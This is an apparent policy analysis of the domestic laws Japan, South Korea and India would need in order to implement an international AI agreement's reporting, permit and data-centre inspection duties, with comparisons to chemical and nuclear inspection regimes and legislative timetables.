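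Rules made quickly can also be unclear, which is serious when breaking them is a crime. According to a CISTEC commentary, Japanese police arrested three people from Ohkawara Kakohki, a maker of spray dryers, for exporting machines without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the charges just before the trial because they doubted that the export control list covered the machines. Two of the accused had spent almost a year in detention, and the third had fallen ill in custody and died. The ministry revised the entry in November 2025.

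An explanatory note in the new AI chip entry contains a small mistake. It equates 375 trillion operations per second with 2 × 150 trillion, which is 300 trillion. The correct figure is 2 × 187.5 trillion. India's list has a related error.

Dependence on American policy is a further problem because that policy can change quickly. CISTEC (2026) reports that the United States is worried about chips reaching China through other Asian countries, and advises Japan to bear this in mind. In January 2026, however, the United States opened a route for exporting Nvidia's H200 to China, subject to conditions that include independent testing. The H200 is well above the threshold on Japan's list, so a Japanese trader still needs a licence to export a chip that an American company may be able to sell to the same customer.

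The sample agreement would make this harder to manage if China joined. Japan and South Korea would ask China to report its training runs and admit inspectors while helping the United States limit China's supply of chips. China could reasonably demand easier access to chips in return, and the two governments could not offer much without American consent, because most advanced chips depend on American technology.

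## Legal grounds for international inspections in the three states

Japan, South Korea and India already admit international inspectors to private chemical plants and to at least some of their nuclear sites. The statutes that authorise those visits cover only toxic chemicals and nuclear material, so inspectors could not use them to enter a data centre. All three states would need a new statute to carry out the inspection duty in the sample agreement, but its drafters could copy much of the wording from the existing ones.

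### What an inspector needs from domestic law

To check a data centre, a team of international inspectors would need:

- a right of entry that binds the building's owner as well as the developer that rents chips there;
- access to records and equipment, and permission to question staff;
- immunity from arrest and lawsuits, so that nobody can detain an inspector or seize the team's notes;
- rules on trade secrets, including what the team may copy and take away;
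- penalties for anyone who locks the door, stalls or falsifies records.

A clear immunity clause in the agreement would probably be enough to grant immunity in Japan and South Korea, and India could grant it by notification. The other items on the list need a statute.

### Japan's chemical and nuclear laws

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects factories to check whether states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Kubo (2013), an official at Japan's economy ministry, explains that companies tell the ministry how much of certain chemicals they make, use and trade, and the ministry declares the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit some of the plants. According to the ministry's summary, they check that a plant has none of the most dangerous chemicals and that its work matches the declaration.

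Article 30 of Japan's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995) lets international inspectors enter places that handle toxic chemicals or their ingredients, and other places that the OPCW designates. They can photograph documents and equipment, question people and take small samples. A Japanese official must be present, and the inspectors must stay within the scope of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article 31 lets them install seals and monitoring devices in licensed plants. Under Article 32, the minister can order companies to answer questions from the OPCW or another member state.

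The penalty for refusing or obstructing an inspection is a fine of up to 300,000 yen, about 1,900 dollars. A court can fine the company as well as the employee.

Inspectors normally give notice. According to the ministry's outline of the procedure, plants with more dangerous chemicals get at least 48 hours' notice before the team arrives in Japan, and the inspection can last up to 96 hours. Other plants get at least 120 hours' notice, and the inspection can last up to 24 hours. With 48 hours' notice, an AI developer could easily alter its training logs, although it would struggle to move thousands of chips.

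Japan's *Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material, Nuclear Fuel Material and Reactors* (1957) gives similar powers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which applies safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under Article 68(7), IAEA inspectors may enter the premises of companies that use internationally controlled material, read their records and question staff, with a Japanese official or authorised inspector present.

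Article 68(8) implements Japan's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to information and sites. States developed the model for such protocols after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq that ordinary safeguards had missed. Article 68(8) lets inspectors visit any other place the IAEA designates, within the protocol's limits. They can examine documents and request samples, but the provision does not mention questioning people. Japanese officials can question people under Article 68(4), so an IAEA inspector might have to ask questions through them. The maximum fine for refusing either kind of IAEA inspection is 1 million yen.

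### When a Japanese inspection needs a warrant

Article 35 of Japan's Constitution generally requires a judge's warrant before officials enter premises, search them or seize papers. Neither weapons law requires a warrant for international inspections. The Kawasaki ruling of 1972, which concerned a tax inspection, suggests that such inspections are lawful without one.

A tax office in Kawasaki suspected a taxpayer of understating their income for 1962. The taxpayer refused to show officials the sales and purchase ledgers, and prosecutors charged the taxpayer with refusing the inspection. The defence argued that the law was unconstitutional because it forced people to accept inspections without a warrant.

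The Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the appeal on 22 November 1972. It held that Article 35 can apply outside criminal procedure, but that this inspection did not need a warrant for several reasons:

1. Its purpose was to assess tax accurately, rather than to prosecute anyone.
2. It did not generally serve to gather criminal evidence. The law defined whom officials could inspect by their connection to the tax system, whether or not anyone suspected them of a crime.
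3. The pressure was indirect. People who refused risked punishment, but officials could not force their way in.
4. Fair taxation required effective inspections, and the pressure was not out of proportion to that aim.

Regular visits to every data centre above a certain size would probably pass this test. Visits prompted by an accusation would be harder to defend. If another state alleged that a Tokyo developer was training without a permit, and Japanese law made that a crime, the inspection would resemble a search for evidence. The Diet could require a warrant for such visits or bar prosecutors from using what the inspectors found. The existing weapons laws specify that Japanese officials' entry powers are not for criminal investigation, but contain no similar provision for international inspectors.

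The ruling also affects penalties. A fine of 300,000 yen would not deter a developer that had spent 140 million dollars on a training run. The Diet could set a much higher fine, because the court accepted a punishment that it considered not necessarily light. But a court could treat a punishment as equivalent to physical force if it were so severe that a company had no real choice.

### South Korea's weapons laws

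The United Nations list of South Korea's weapons controls includes a 2006 act that bans the manufacture of chemical and biological weapons and controls the production and trade of certain chemicals and biological agents. The act provides the domestic basis for OPCW inspections of South Korean chemical plants. There are no equivalent inspections for biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. An AI statute would likewise not lead to inspections if the agreement promised them but the parties never set up a body to carry them out.

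The 1540 Committee (2010), which monitors how states carry out the Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction, cites Article 6 of South Korea's Constitution, which makes approved treaties domestic law. That article can support a general ban, but it is less useful for inspections, because a factory owner needs to know who may enter and what they may examine.

Article 98(4) of South Korea's *Nuclear Safety Act* (Korean Law Information Center, 2020) allows IAEA inspectors to enter the premises of anyone who handles internationally controlled materials or does related research. They can inspect records and facilities, question people and take samples under the supervision of South Korean officials. Article 98(5) lets them install seals and monitoring equipment.

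Three other features of the Act would be useful for AI:

- Like the Japanese law, it also admits inspectors from governments that supplied nuclear material. The United States might ask for a similar right to check AI chips that it had allowed companies to export.
- If South Korean officials find a breach of an international commitment during their own inspections, they can order the company to correct it.
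- Employers cannot dismiss workers for giving evidence during an inspection, and the regulator can pay rewards to people who report violations. Employees may be the best source of information about a hidden training run.

South Korean courts also distinguish administrative checks from criminal searches. In 2013 the Supreme Court allowed customs officers to open an international parcel and test its contents without a warrant, because this was a routine customs check. In 2016 it required a warrant when officers seized goods as part of a drug investigation. An AI inspection prompted by a suspected crime could therefore raise the same problem as in Japan.

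### The experiments South Korea disclosed in 2004

South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. The government then had to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that its ordinary safeguards agreement did not cover, and give the IAEA access to more sites. The government had earlier refused IAEA requests to visit a laser laboratory at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon, arguing that the protocol was not yet in force.

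While preparing its first declaration, the government learned that scientists at the institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. It told the IAEA in August 2004. The scientists had produced about 200 milligrams with an average enrichment of 10% and a maximum of 77%. The investigation also covered the separation of less than a gram of plutonium in Seoul in the early 1980s. IAEA samples from the 1990s had already raised questions about that work.

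The quantities were far too small for a bomb, but South Korea should have declared the experiments under its ordinary safeguards agreement. In November 2004 the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council.

The protocol helped expose the laser experiments before inspectors found them, because officials had to ask laboratories what they had done and knew that the IAEA could follow up. The two parts of the sample agreement could work together in the same way. A government that has to report large training runs will question developers more carefully if inspectors may later compare its report with the developers' records.

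### India's chemical inspections

India's chemical weapons act, whose slow start delayed its application to companies until 2005, gives inspectors more detailed rights than the Japanese law does. The National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, the agency that oversees India's duties under the treaty, publishes the relevant chapter. Section 19 lets inspectors visit companies that make or handle listed chemicals. They can:

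- interview staff in the presence of an Indian enforcement officer;
- demand relevant documents and records;
- photograph an object or building if they cannot otherwise resolve a question about it;
- take samples and analyse them on site.

The section also gives inspectors the immunities set out in the convention. It allows challenge inspections, which one member of the convention can request if it suspects another of a breach. In its reasons for the act, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, the government acknowledged that these inspections could happen at short notice at any facility or location.

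Under section 19(7), inspectors cannot send samples to a laboratory outside India. This protects companies' secrets but prevents an independent laboratory abroad from checking a disputed result. A similar rule in an AI act could require inspectors to study training logs on the developer's premises. That would be workable if they could bring their own computers, but much less workable if they had to rely on the developer's.

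The Parliament of India text sets severe penalties. Under section 45, anyone who delays or obstructs an inspector faces between one year and life in prison. Section 44 sets the same range for disclosing confidential information from declarations or inspections. Prosecutors need the central government's approval, which reduces the risk of a long sentence for a minor delay. Section 10 provides a more practical form of pressure, because the authority can order a company's closure or have its electricity cut off, and a data centre could not operate for long without power.

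Indian officers can also search premises for evidence of an offence. In some circumstances, they can enter without a warrant and break open a door if they meet resistance. International inspectors do not have these powers.

An Indian AI act would need to limit inspectors' discretion. In *District Registrar v Canara Bank* (2004), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let authorised people enter private premises and seize documents to look for unpaid stamp duty. The law did not set adequate conditions for using this power, and the court found that it violated privacy. A statute that specified which data centres were open to inspection, which records inspectors could see and why would be easier to defend.

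### Nuclear safeguards for India's civilian sites

Japan and South Korea, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. India is outside the treaty and chooses which facilities to submit to safeguards. Under its nuclear deal with the United States, it agreed to classify 14 of its 22 power reactors as civilian and place them under safeguards. Its main agreement with the IAEA took effect in 2009 and applies to facilities that India adds to a list.

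India's Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, is much narrower than South Korea's. It mainly covers reports on nuclear exports and practical arrangements for inspectors, and does not give the IAEA wider access to undeclared sites. If Indian scientists repeated the Daejeon experiments in a military laboratory, the protocol would not oblige India to disclose them.

India's nuclear safeguards are also an incomplete model for private data centres. State-controlled companies run the civilian power reactors, so the government can instruct them to admit inspectors. It has no such control over a private company that trains AI models on its own chips.

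### Inspecting a private data centre

Suppose a developer reports a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the sample agreement's permit limit. Inspectors visit the data centre and ask for its chip inventory and training logs. The inventory lists 20,000 chips, each capable of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and the logs show that the run lasted 150 days. If the run had used every chip throughout, the total would be:

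20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (150 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This exceeds the limit, but the developer's report could still be accurate if half the chips were idle or used by other customers. To find out, inspectors would need the data centre's records on those customers, who may have no duties under the agreement.

| State | What existing law allows | What a new statute must add |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | A visit if the data centre and the developer agree | Entry with a Japanese official present; access to inventories and logs; a much larger fine than in the weapons laws |
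| South Korea | A visit by agreement; only ministry officials can investigate suspected breaches of the AI Basic Act | A separate right for international inspectors, including visits without suspicion; access to customers' records |
| India | A visit by agreement, or to the government's own data centres; the cyber agency can demand some information | Entry to private sites; defined limits on searches; proportionate penalties |

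South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the power to investigate only to the ministry, so an international inspector would lack legal grounds to inspect even when accompanying ministry officials. In all three states, consent would be an unreliable substitute for a statute, because either the building's owner or the developer could refuse.

The statute should therefore let officials demand records from anyone who holds them. Japan's chemical weapons law similarly lets the minister require reports from "other persons" as well as from those who handle chemicals. An AI statute could require the data centre to keep an inventory and the developer to preserve its logs, and set a separate penalty for destroying either after receiving notice of an inspection.

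### Excluding military sites

The sample agreement has no exception for military sites, so the parties would have to negotiate one before each state could write it into its statute.

Japan's chemical weapons law applies to the state, with special arrangements for one government facility that researches protection against toxic chemicals. International inspectors can enter the facility, but the head of the responsible government body, rather than the economy minister, chooses the official who accompanies them. Japan could use this arrangement for less sensitive defence data centres and exclude others by a Cabinet order based on the agreed exception.

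South Korea could reuse the test in its AI Basic Act, which excludes systems that the government designates as solely for defence or security. The inspection statute would need to apply that test to computers as well as AI systems, because a military developer might rent chips in a commercial data centre.

India would probably prefer a list of civilian data centres open to inspection, as in its nuclear agreement. A list is simple to apply, but a state could leave off the site where it trained its largest model. The government might also want the power to refuse some inspections on security or economic grounds, as it can under its chemical weapons act. Economic grounds would be far too broad for AI, since almost every large training run has commercial value.

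Buildings shared with the armed forces can stay partly open to inspectors. If the armed forces used 2,000 of the 20,000 chips in the earlier example, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, a quarter of the permit limit. Inspectors might accept a locked military section of that size if they could confirm the number of chips and that no cables connected them to a larger cluster. They could not accept a locked section of 15,000 chips on the same terms, because those chips could exceed the limit within a year.

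### Trade secrets and managed access

Developers can reasonably object that training logs contain much more than the amount of compute used. The logs may reveal how a company mixed its training data, adjusted the model and recovered from failures, which could save a competitor months of work. Inspectors might also see customers' data or introduce malicious software, and their immunity could leave a developer without an effective legal remedy.

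The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states some control over who inspects them. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's translation of its rules, a state can reject proposed inspectors within 30 days without giving reasons. It can also object later, but once it has been notified of an inspection, it cannot have anyone removed from that team. For challenge inspections, the same rules require the smallest team that can do the job and exclude nationals of the accusing and inspected states.

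Once a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention begins, inspectors and the host state negotiate how much the team can see, a process called managed access in the text reproduced by the legal publisher Acts Online. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, restrict chemical analysis to particular substances or let inspectors into a random selection of rooms. If it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns in another way. India's chemical weapons act makes its national authority responsible for these negotiations.

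The Additional Protocol also allows managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, provided that the IAEA can still check for undeclared nuclear activity. In the early 1980s, Japan helped to develop a related compromise for uranium enrichment plants, whose owners wanted to hide the design of their centrifuges. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year, to check that nobody had changed the pipework to make weapons-grade uranium.

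At a data centre, managed access might let inspectors count chips and read the dates, duration and total compute of each run, while the developer kept the training data and model weights hidden. All analysis could take place on an isolated computer kept in the building. Some methods used at chemical plants would not work, however. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host log off its computer systems to protect secrets, but a data centre's systems contain the evidence inspectors need.

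Inspectors would also need to test whether a summary was true. They could compare it with electricity records, or choose a short stretch of training at random and ask the developer to repeat it while they watched. Repeating the training would provide stronger evidence but require access to more of the developer's methods. The parties should choose the method in the agreement, because a developer negotiating during an inspection would have an incentive to offer only the electricity records.

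Managed access limits what inspectors learn, but it does not compensate a developer for leaks. Under the chemical convention, the OPCW's head can waive an inspector's immunity after a serious breach of confidentiality, but the organisation is not liable for the breach. Developers would have good reason to ask for more protection in an AI agreement, such as a compensation fund paid for by the parties.

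## How long each route takes

Suppose Japan, South Korea and India signed the sample agreement on 11 January 2027. The first duties on developers could start after about five weeks in India, nine in South Korea and twenty in Japan if each country used its fastest lawful route. Their ordinary procedures would take from six months to four years. Most of the difference comes from drafting, party politics and preparation, because the fixed legal periods rarely add up to more than three months.

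### Japan's calendar

The Diet's ordinary session opens in January and lasts 150 days. The Cabinet can call extraordinary sessions at other times. The autumn 2026 session opened on 5 October, and the parties agreed on a 69-day session ending on 12 December, according to News On Japan's *Tax Relief and Electoral Reform in Focus at Next Extraordinary Diet Session*. If a bill is still pending when a session ends, it normally lapses unless the house votes to let a committee keep working on it.

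Article 53 of Japan's Constitution (*Chapter 4. The Diet*) allows a quarter of the members of either house to demand an extraordinary session, but sets no deadline for holding one. A member of the upper house asked the courts to declare a limit of 20 days, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2023 (*Judgments of the Supreme Court*).

Chapter VI of Japan's *Administrative Procedure Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 1993) usually requires a 30-day comment period for draft orders, but not for bills. Agencies can shorten the period if they explain why, or skip it if the public interest requires the order urgently. A new act takes effect 20 days after promulgation unless it sets another date.

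The Diet can move much faster when the parties agree. On 10 March 2020 the Cabinet submitted a bill to extend an influenza law to Covid-19. Both houses had passed it by 13 March, and it took effect the next day. But that bill was a short amendment to an existing law, whereas a permit system for AI training would have to be drafted from scratch.

### South Korea's waiting periods

South Korean ministries must normally publish draft bills and decrees for at least 40 days, and draft notices for at least 20. A bill introduced by Assembly members, which takes ten signatures, is exempt from the 40-day requirement, so governments often ask friendly members to introduce urgent bills.

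The Assembly has waiting periods of its own:

- A committee cannot take up an amendment until 15 days after receiving it, or 20 days for a new act or a treaty.
- The Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks the wording of other committees' bills, waits another five days.
- The full Assembly waits one day after the committee reports.

Members can waive these periods for urgent bills. The president then has 15 days to promulgate the act or send it back. By default, an act takes effect 20 days after promulgation, but one that imposes duties should normally allow at least 30 days.

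The legislative calendar rarely delays a South Korean bill. The National Assembly's regular session opens on 1 September and lasts up to 100 days, and the president or a quarter of the Assembly's members can call extra sessions of up to 30 days. Pending bills carry over from one session to the next until the Assembly's term ends in May 2028.

### India's sessions and consultation policy

India's Parliament usually meets three times a year, and no more than six months may pass between sessions. A new session requires at least 14 days' notice, but the government needs to give only two days' notice to recall a session it has not formally ended (Nair, 2026, *Crucial bills lined up for winter session in December first week*). The government used the shorter route in November 2026. *Centre seeks to reconvene Lok Sabha on Nov 30* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported on 26 November that the government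 wanted the lower house, the Lok Sabha, to reconvene on 30 November.

The president ended that session on 4 December, and the winter session runs from 21 to 30 December, according to Prokerala's *Winter Session of Parliament to commence on Dec 21*. The budget session normally opens around the end of January, breaks from mid-February to early March and ends in early April.

A 2014 policy tells ministries to publish draft bills for at least 30 days, with an explanation of their likely effects. It is not law, and a ministry can skip the consultation if it gives the Cabinet its reasons. An act takes effect when the president signs it, unless the act lets the government set the date.

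Laying rules before India's Parliament for 30 days doesn't delay them, because they are already in force, but it leaves companies uncertain for longer about whether the rules will change. The winter session lasts only ten days, so if a rule is laid on the first day, Parliament could still change it well into the budget session.

### Emergency powers

Article 123 of the Indian Constitution lets the president issue an ordinance if immediate action is necessary and at least one house is not in session. An ordinance has the force of an act and can create offences. In September 2019 the government used one to ban the sale of electronic cigarettes, with prison terms for sellers. Parliament replaced the ordinance with an act in December.

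An ordinance expires six weeks after both houses have reassembled, or earlier if both reject it. Because sessions can be up to six months apart, it can last at most about seven and a half months. The state of Bihar avoided a similar limit by repeatedly reissuing the same ordinances, some for more than ten years. In D. C. Wadhwa v State of Bihar (1987), the Supreme Court called this practice a fraud on the Constitution.

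Seven judges went further in Krishna Kumar Singh v State of Bihar (2017), which concerned ordinances taking over private Sanskrit schools. They held that a government must lay every ordinance before the legislature and that courts can examine whether it had relevant grounds for issuing it. They also held that rights and liabilities created by an ordinance do not automatically survive its expiry. If an ordinance on training permits lapsed, a developer that had not yet paid a fine under it could therefore argue that the fine had lapsed too.

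South Korea's Article 76 is much stricter. In a grave crisis, such as internal turmoil, an external threat, a natural disaster or an economic emergency, the president can issue orders with the force of an act. The order must be urgently needed for national security or public order, and there must be no time for the Assembly to convene. A separate power covers major hostilities when the Assembly cannot meet. In both cases the president must promptly seek the Assembly's approval, and the order lapses if the Assembly refuses.

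Presidents have used the article once under the present Constitution, in August 1993, when Kim Young-sam required people to use their real names for financial transactions. He gave no warning, so that people could not hide their money first. The Constitutional Court upheld the order in 1996, but said a president could not use this power merely to prevent a crisis that might happen. Under that reasoning, a president could not use the article to require permits for future training runs, but might be able to order the shutdown of a model that was already disrupting the banks.

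Japan has no equivalent. The prewar constitution let the emperor issue emergency ordinances, but the drafters of the present one left that power out. If the lower house has been dissolved, the Cabinet can convene the upper house alone in an emergency, but measures the upper house passes lapse unless the new lower house agrees to them within ten days of the next session opening. Disaster law also lets the Cabinet issue emergency orders while the Diet is not sitting, but only on matters such as rationing, prices and debts.

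### A timetable from 11 January 2027

The fastest routes below assume that each government acts urgently, keeps its own lawmakers united and gets no help from the opposition. They include four weeks to draft reporting duties and twelve to draft rules for permits and inspections. The time for each step comes from a legal rule, a precedent or an estimate.

| State and duty | Fastest route | How the time is made up | Ordinary route (estimate) |
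|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: report training runs | 20 weeks | Drafting, 4 weeks (estimate); lower house, 19 days (precedent); upper house, 60 days (rule); second vote and promulgation, 1 week (estimate); wait before taking effect, 20 days (rule) | 12 months |
| Japan: report incidents | 20 weeks | The same bill | 12 months |
| Japan: permits | 28 weeks | The same steps, with 12 weeks of drafting (estimate) | 30 months |
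| Japan: inspectors | 28 weeks | The same bill as permits | 30 months |
| South Korea: report training runs | 14 weeks | Drafting, 4 weeks (estimate); comments on a decree, 40 days (rule); review and signature, 30 days (precedent) | 6 months |
| South Korea: report incidents | 9 weeks | Drafting, 4 weeks (estimate); ministry notice, 37 days (precedent) | 6 months |
| South Korea: permits | 25 weeks | Drafting, 12 weeks (estimate); Assembly waiting periods, 26 days (rule); debate, 3 weeks (estimate); promulgation, 15 days (rule); wait before taking effect, 30 days (rule) | 24 months |
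| South Korea: inspectors | 25 weeks | The same bill as permits | 24 months |
| India: report training runs | 5 weeks | Drafting, 4 weeks (estimate); Parliament and signature, 1 week (precedent) | 24 months |
| India: report incidents | 5 weeks | The same bill | 24 months |
| India: permits | 13 weeks | Drafting, 12 weeks (estimate); ordinance, 1 week (estimate) | 48 months |
| India: inspectors | 13 weeks | The same ordinance | 48 months |

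The 19-day figure for Japan is the time the lower house took to pass a bill cutting 31 of its seats. The ruling parties and one opposition party introduced the bill on 12 November 2026 (Jiji Press, *Japan's Ruling Parties, DPFP Submit Lower House Seat Cut Bill*, 2026), and the lower house passed it on 1 December. An AI bill might take longer in February, when the lower house is busy with the budget.

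The South Korean precedents are the 2019 change to the list of trusted export destinations and the original decree under the AI Basic Act. These two routes would cover only part of the agreement's duties. Requiring reports before training would take an amendment to the Act, which would need about 17 weeks if National Assembly members introduced it.

The five-week estimate for India is based on Parliament moving as quickly as it did on the SHANTI Act in December 2025. A reporting bill would be ready on 8 February, a few days before Parliament's usual break. If Parliament didn't pass it before the break, the bill would have to wait until March. A permit law would be ready around 5 April, when Parliament has usually just ended its session, so the government could issue an ordinance. If the next session opened in late July, Parliament would have to pass an act to replace the ordinance by early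 September.

The fastest figures don't include the time needed to build an agency that can judge applications. Inspections also could not begin until the agreement entered into force and the international body hired inspectors.

The ordinary figures are based on how long comparable laws have taken. South Korea gave companies about a year to prepare for the AI Basic Act. The 12-month figure for Japan depends on the government adding both reporting duties to the AI bill it is already drafting. A permit bill would probably wait for the 2028 session.

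The estimate of 48 months for permits in India is close to the time its data protection law is taking to come into effect. The act became law in August 2023. The government issued the main rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet most of their duties, so those duties start in May 2027, about 45 months after enactment.

### If the government lacks a majority

Japan's government lacks a majority in the upper house. In late November, the coalition of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and the Japan Innovation Party had 119 seats and needed 123 votes, while the opposition effectively had 118, according to Jiji Press' *Controversy Lingers despite Censure Motion Defeat at Diet* (2026). The coalition still defeated a censure motion against a minister by four votes, so it can sometimes find the support it needs. The next upper-house election is not until 2028.

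In the lower house, by contrast, Adnkronos' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) gives the LDP 316 of the 465 seats in February's election and its partner 36. Overriding the upper house takes two-thirds of the lower house, or 310 seats, so the LDP could do it alone, but would need its partner if more than six of its own members rebelled. The timetable includes the 60-day wait before an override. If enough of the opposition cooperated and the upper house took three weeks, the Japanese figures would fall from 20 and 28 weeks to about 14 and 22.

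The 60 days must also fit within the session. If the 2027 session opened on 22 January, it would end on 20 June, and the lower house would have to pass a bill by about 20 April to leave time for an override. In the timetable above, the lower house would pass the permit bill around 25 April, so the government would need to extend the session, which *The Diet Law* allows. If the two houses disagree about an extension, the lower house's decision prevails.

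A government that lost its lower-house majority could pass neither the treaty nor the act without opposition votes, and no waiting period would help.

**South Korea.** The governing Democratic Party and a satellite party won 175 of the National Assembly's 300 seats in 2024, against 108 for the People Power Party and its satellite. The government's side still has a working majority. On 6 November 2026 the Assembly passed a bill on alleged misconduct by prosecutors by 167 votes to 1, while the People Power Party boycotted the vote (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes special counsel bill on alleged fabricated indictments*, 2026).

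A minority can delay a vote with a filibuster, speaking without a break. Ending one early takes the votes of three-fifths of all members, so the Democratic Party needs help from smaller parties. The party planned to end the November filibuster after 24 hours, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel bill on alleged fabricated indictments introduced at plenary session* (2026), and the vote took place the next day.

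If the opposition controlled the Assembly, the decree would still take 14 weeks and the ministry notice 9, because neither needs a vote. The permit and inspection duties would depend on the opposition's votes.

**India.** Narendra Modi's alliance won 293 of the 543 seats in the Lok Sabha in 2024, 21 more than it needed for a majority. It could lose that majority if its two largest partners, with 28 seats between them, both left. In December 2026 that looked unlikely to matter. The Lok Sabha passed a constitutional amendment on electoral boundaries by 363 votes to 166, with help from opposition members. *INDIA Bloc Rift Deepens* (Sruti, 2026) reports that two opposition parties whose members had supported the amendment were then excluded from their alliance's strategy talks.

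The government needed 163 votes in the 244-member upper house, the Rajya Sabha, for a two-thirds majority of the full house, according to Hindustan Times' *After Lok Sabha win, NDA seeks crucial majority in Rajya Sabha* (2026). Parliament finished approving the amendment on 3 December. An AI bill would need only a simple majority.

If the Rajya Sabha rejected an AI bill, the president could call a joint sitting, where the larger Lok Sabha would normally prevail. An anti-terrorism bill went through this process in five days in March 2002. But if the Rajya Sabha left the bill undecided, the government would have to wait more than six months for a joint sitting, and an ordinance could expire in the meantime.

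### Where the process stalls

In Japan, bills most often stall over the upper house's schedule. The seat-cut bill reached the upper house on 1 December with 11 days of the session left. Two days later, six opposition parties, including one that had helped introduce the bill, refused to debate it alongside a tax bill, according to *定数削減並行審議応じず* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The ruling parties were considering an extension, according to Jiji Press' *Lower House Passes Seat Cut Bill as Extension Eyed for Current Session* (2026), but the 60 days would not end until 30 January.

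Earlier warnings came in December 2025, when a previous seat-cut bill had to wait for the next session because nobody had debated it (Jiji Press, *Extra Diet Session Closes in Japan*, 2025), and in July 2026, when opposition parties boycotted committees over similar plans (News On Japan, *Opposition Boycott Leaves Diet Committees Running on Empty*). An AI bill could get caught in such a dispute even if most parties supported it. The early sign would be that the upper house had set no date for the bill's first committee debate.

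South Korean bills tend to stall in committee. The November bill on prosecutors had been before the Assembly since April, so the filibuster caused very little of the delay. Committees can also stop working while parties argue over who will chair them. iNews24 (2026) reported that the Democratic Party's acting leader promised in July 2026 to deal with urgent matters even if only 11 standing committees were available. If an AI bill's waiting period has expired and the committee still has not put it on an agenda, the bill is already falling behind the 25-week timetable.

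India's delays usually come before a bill reaches Parliament or after Parliament passes it. The IT ministry's consultation paper on AI is already about a month late. After passage, the clearest warning of delay is a clause that lets the government choose when the act takes effect, especially if no draft rules exist.
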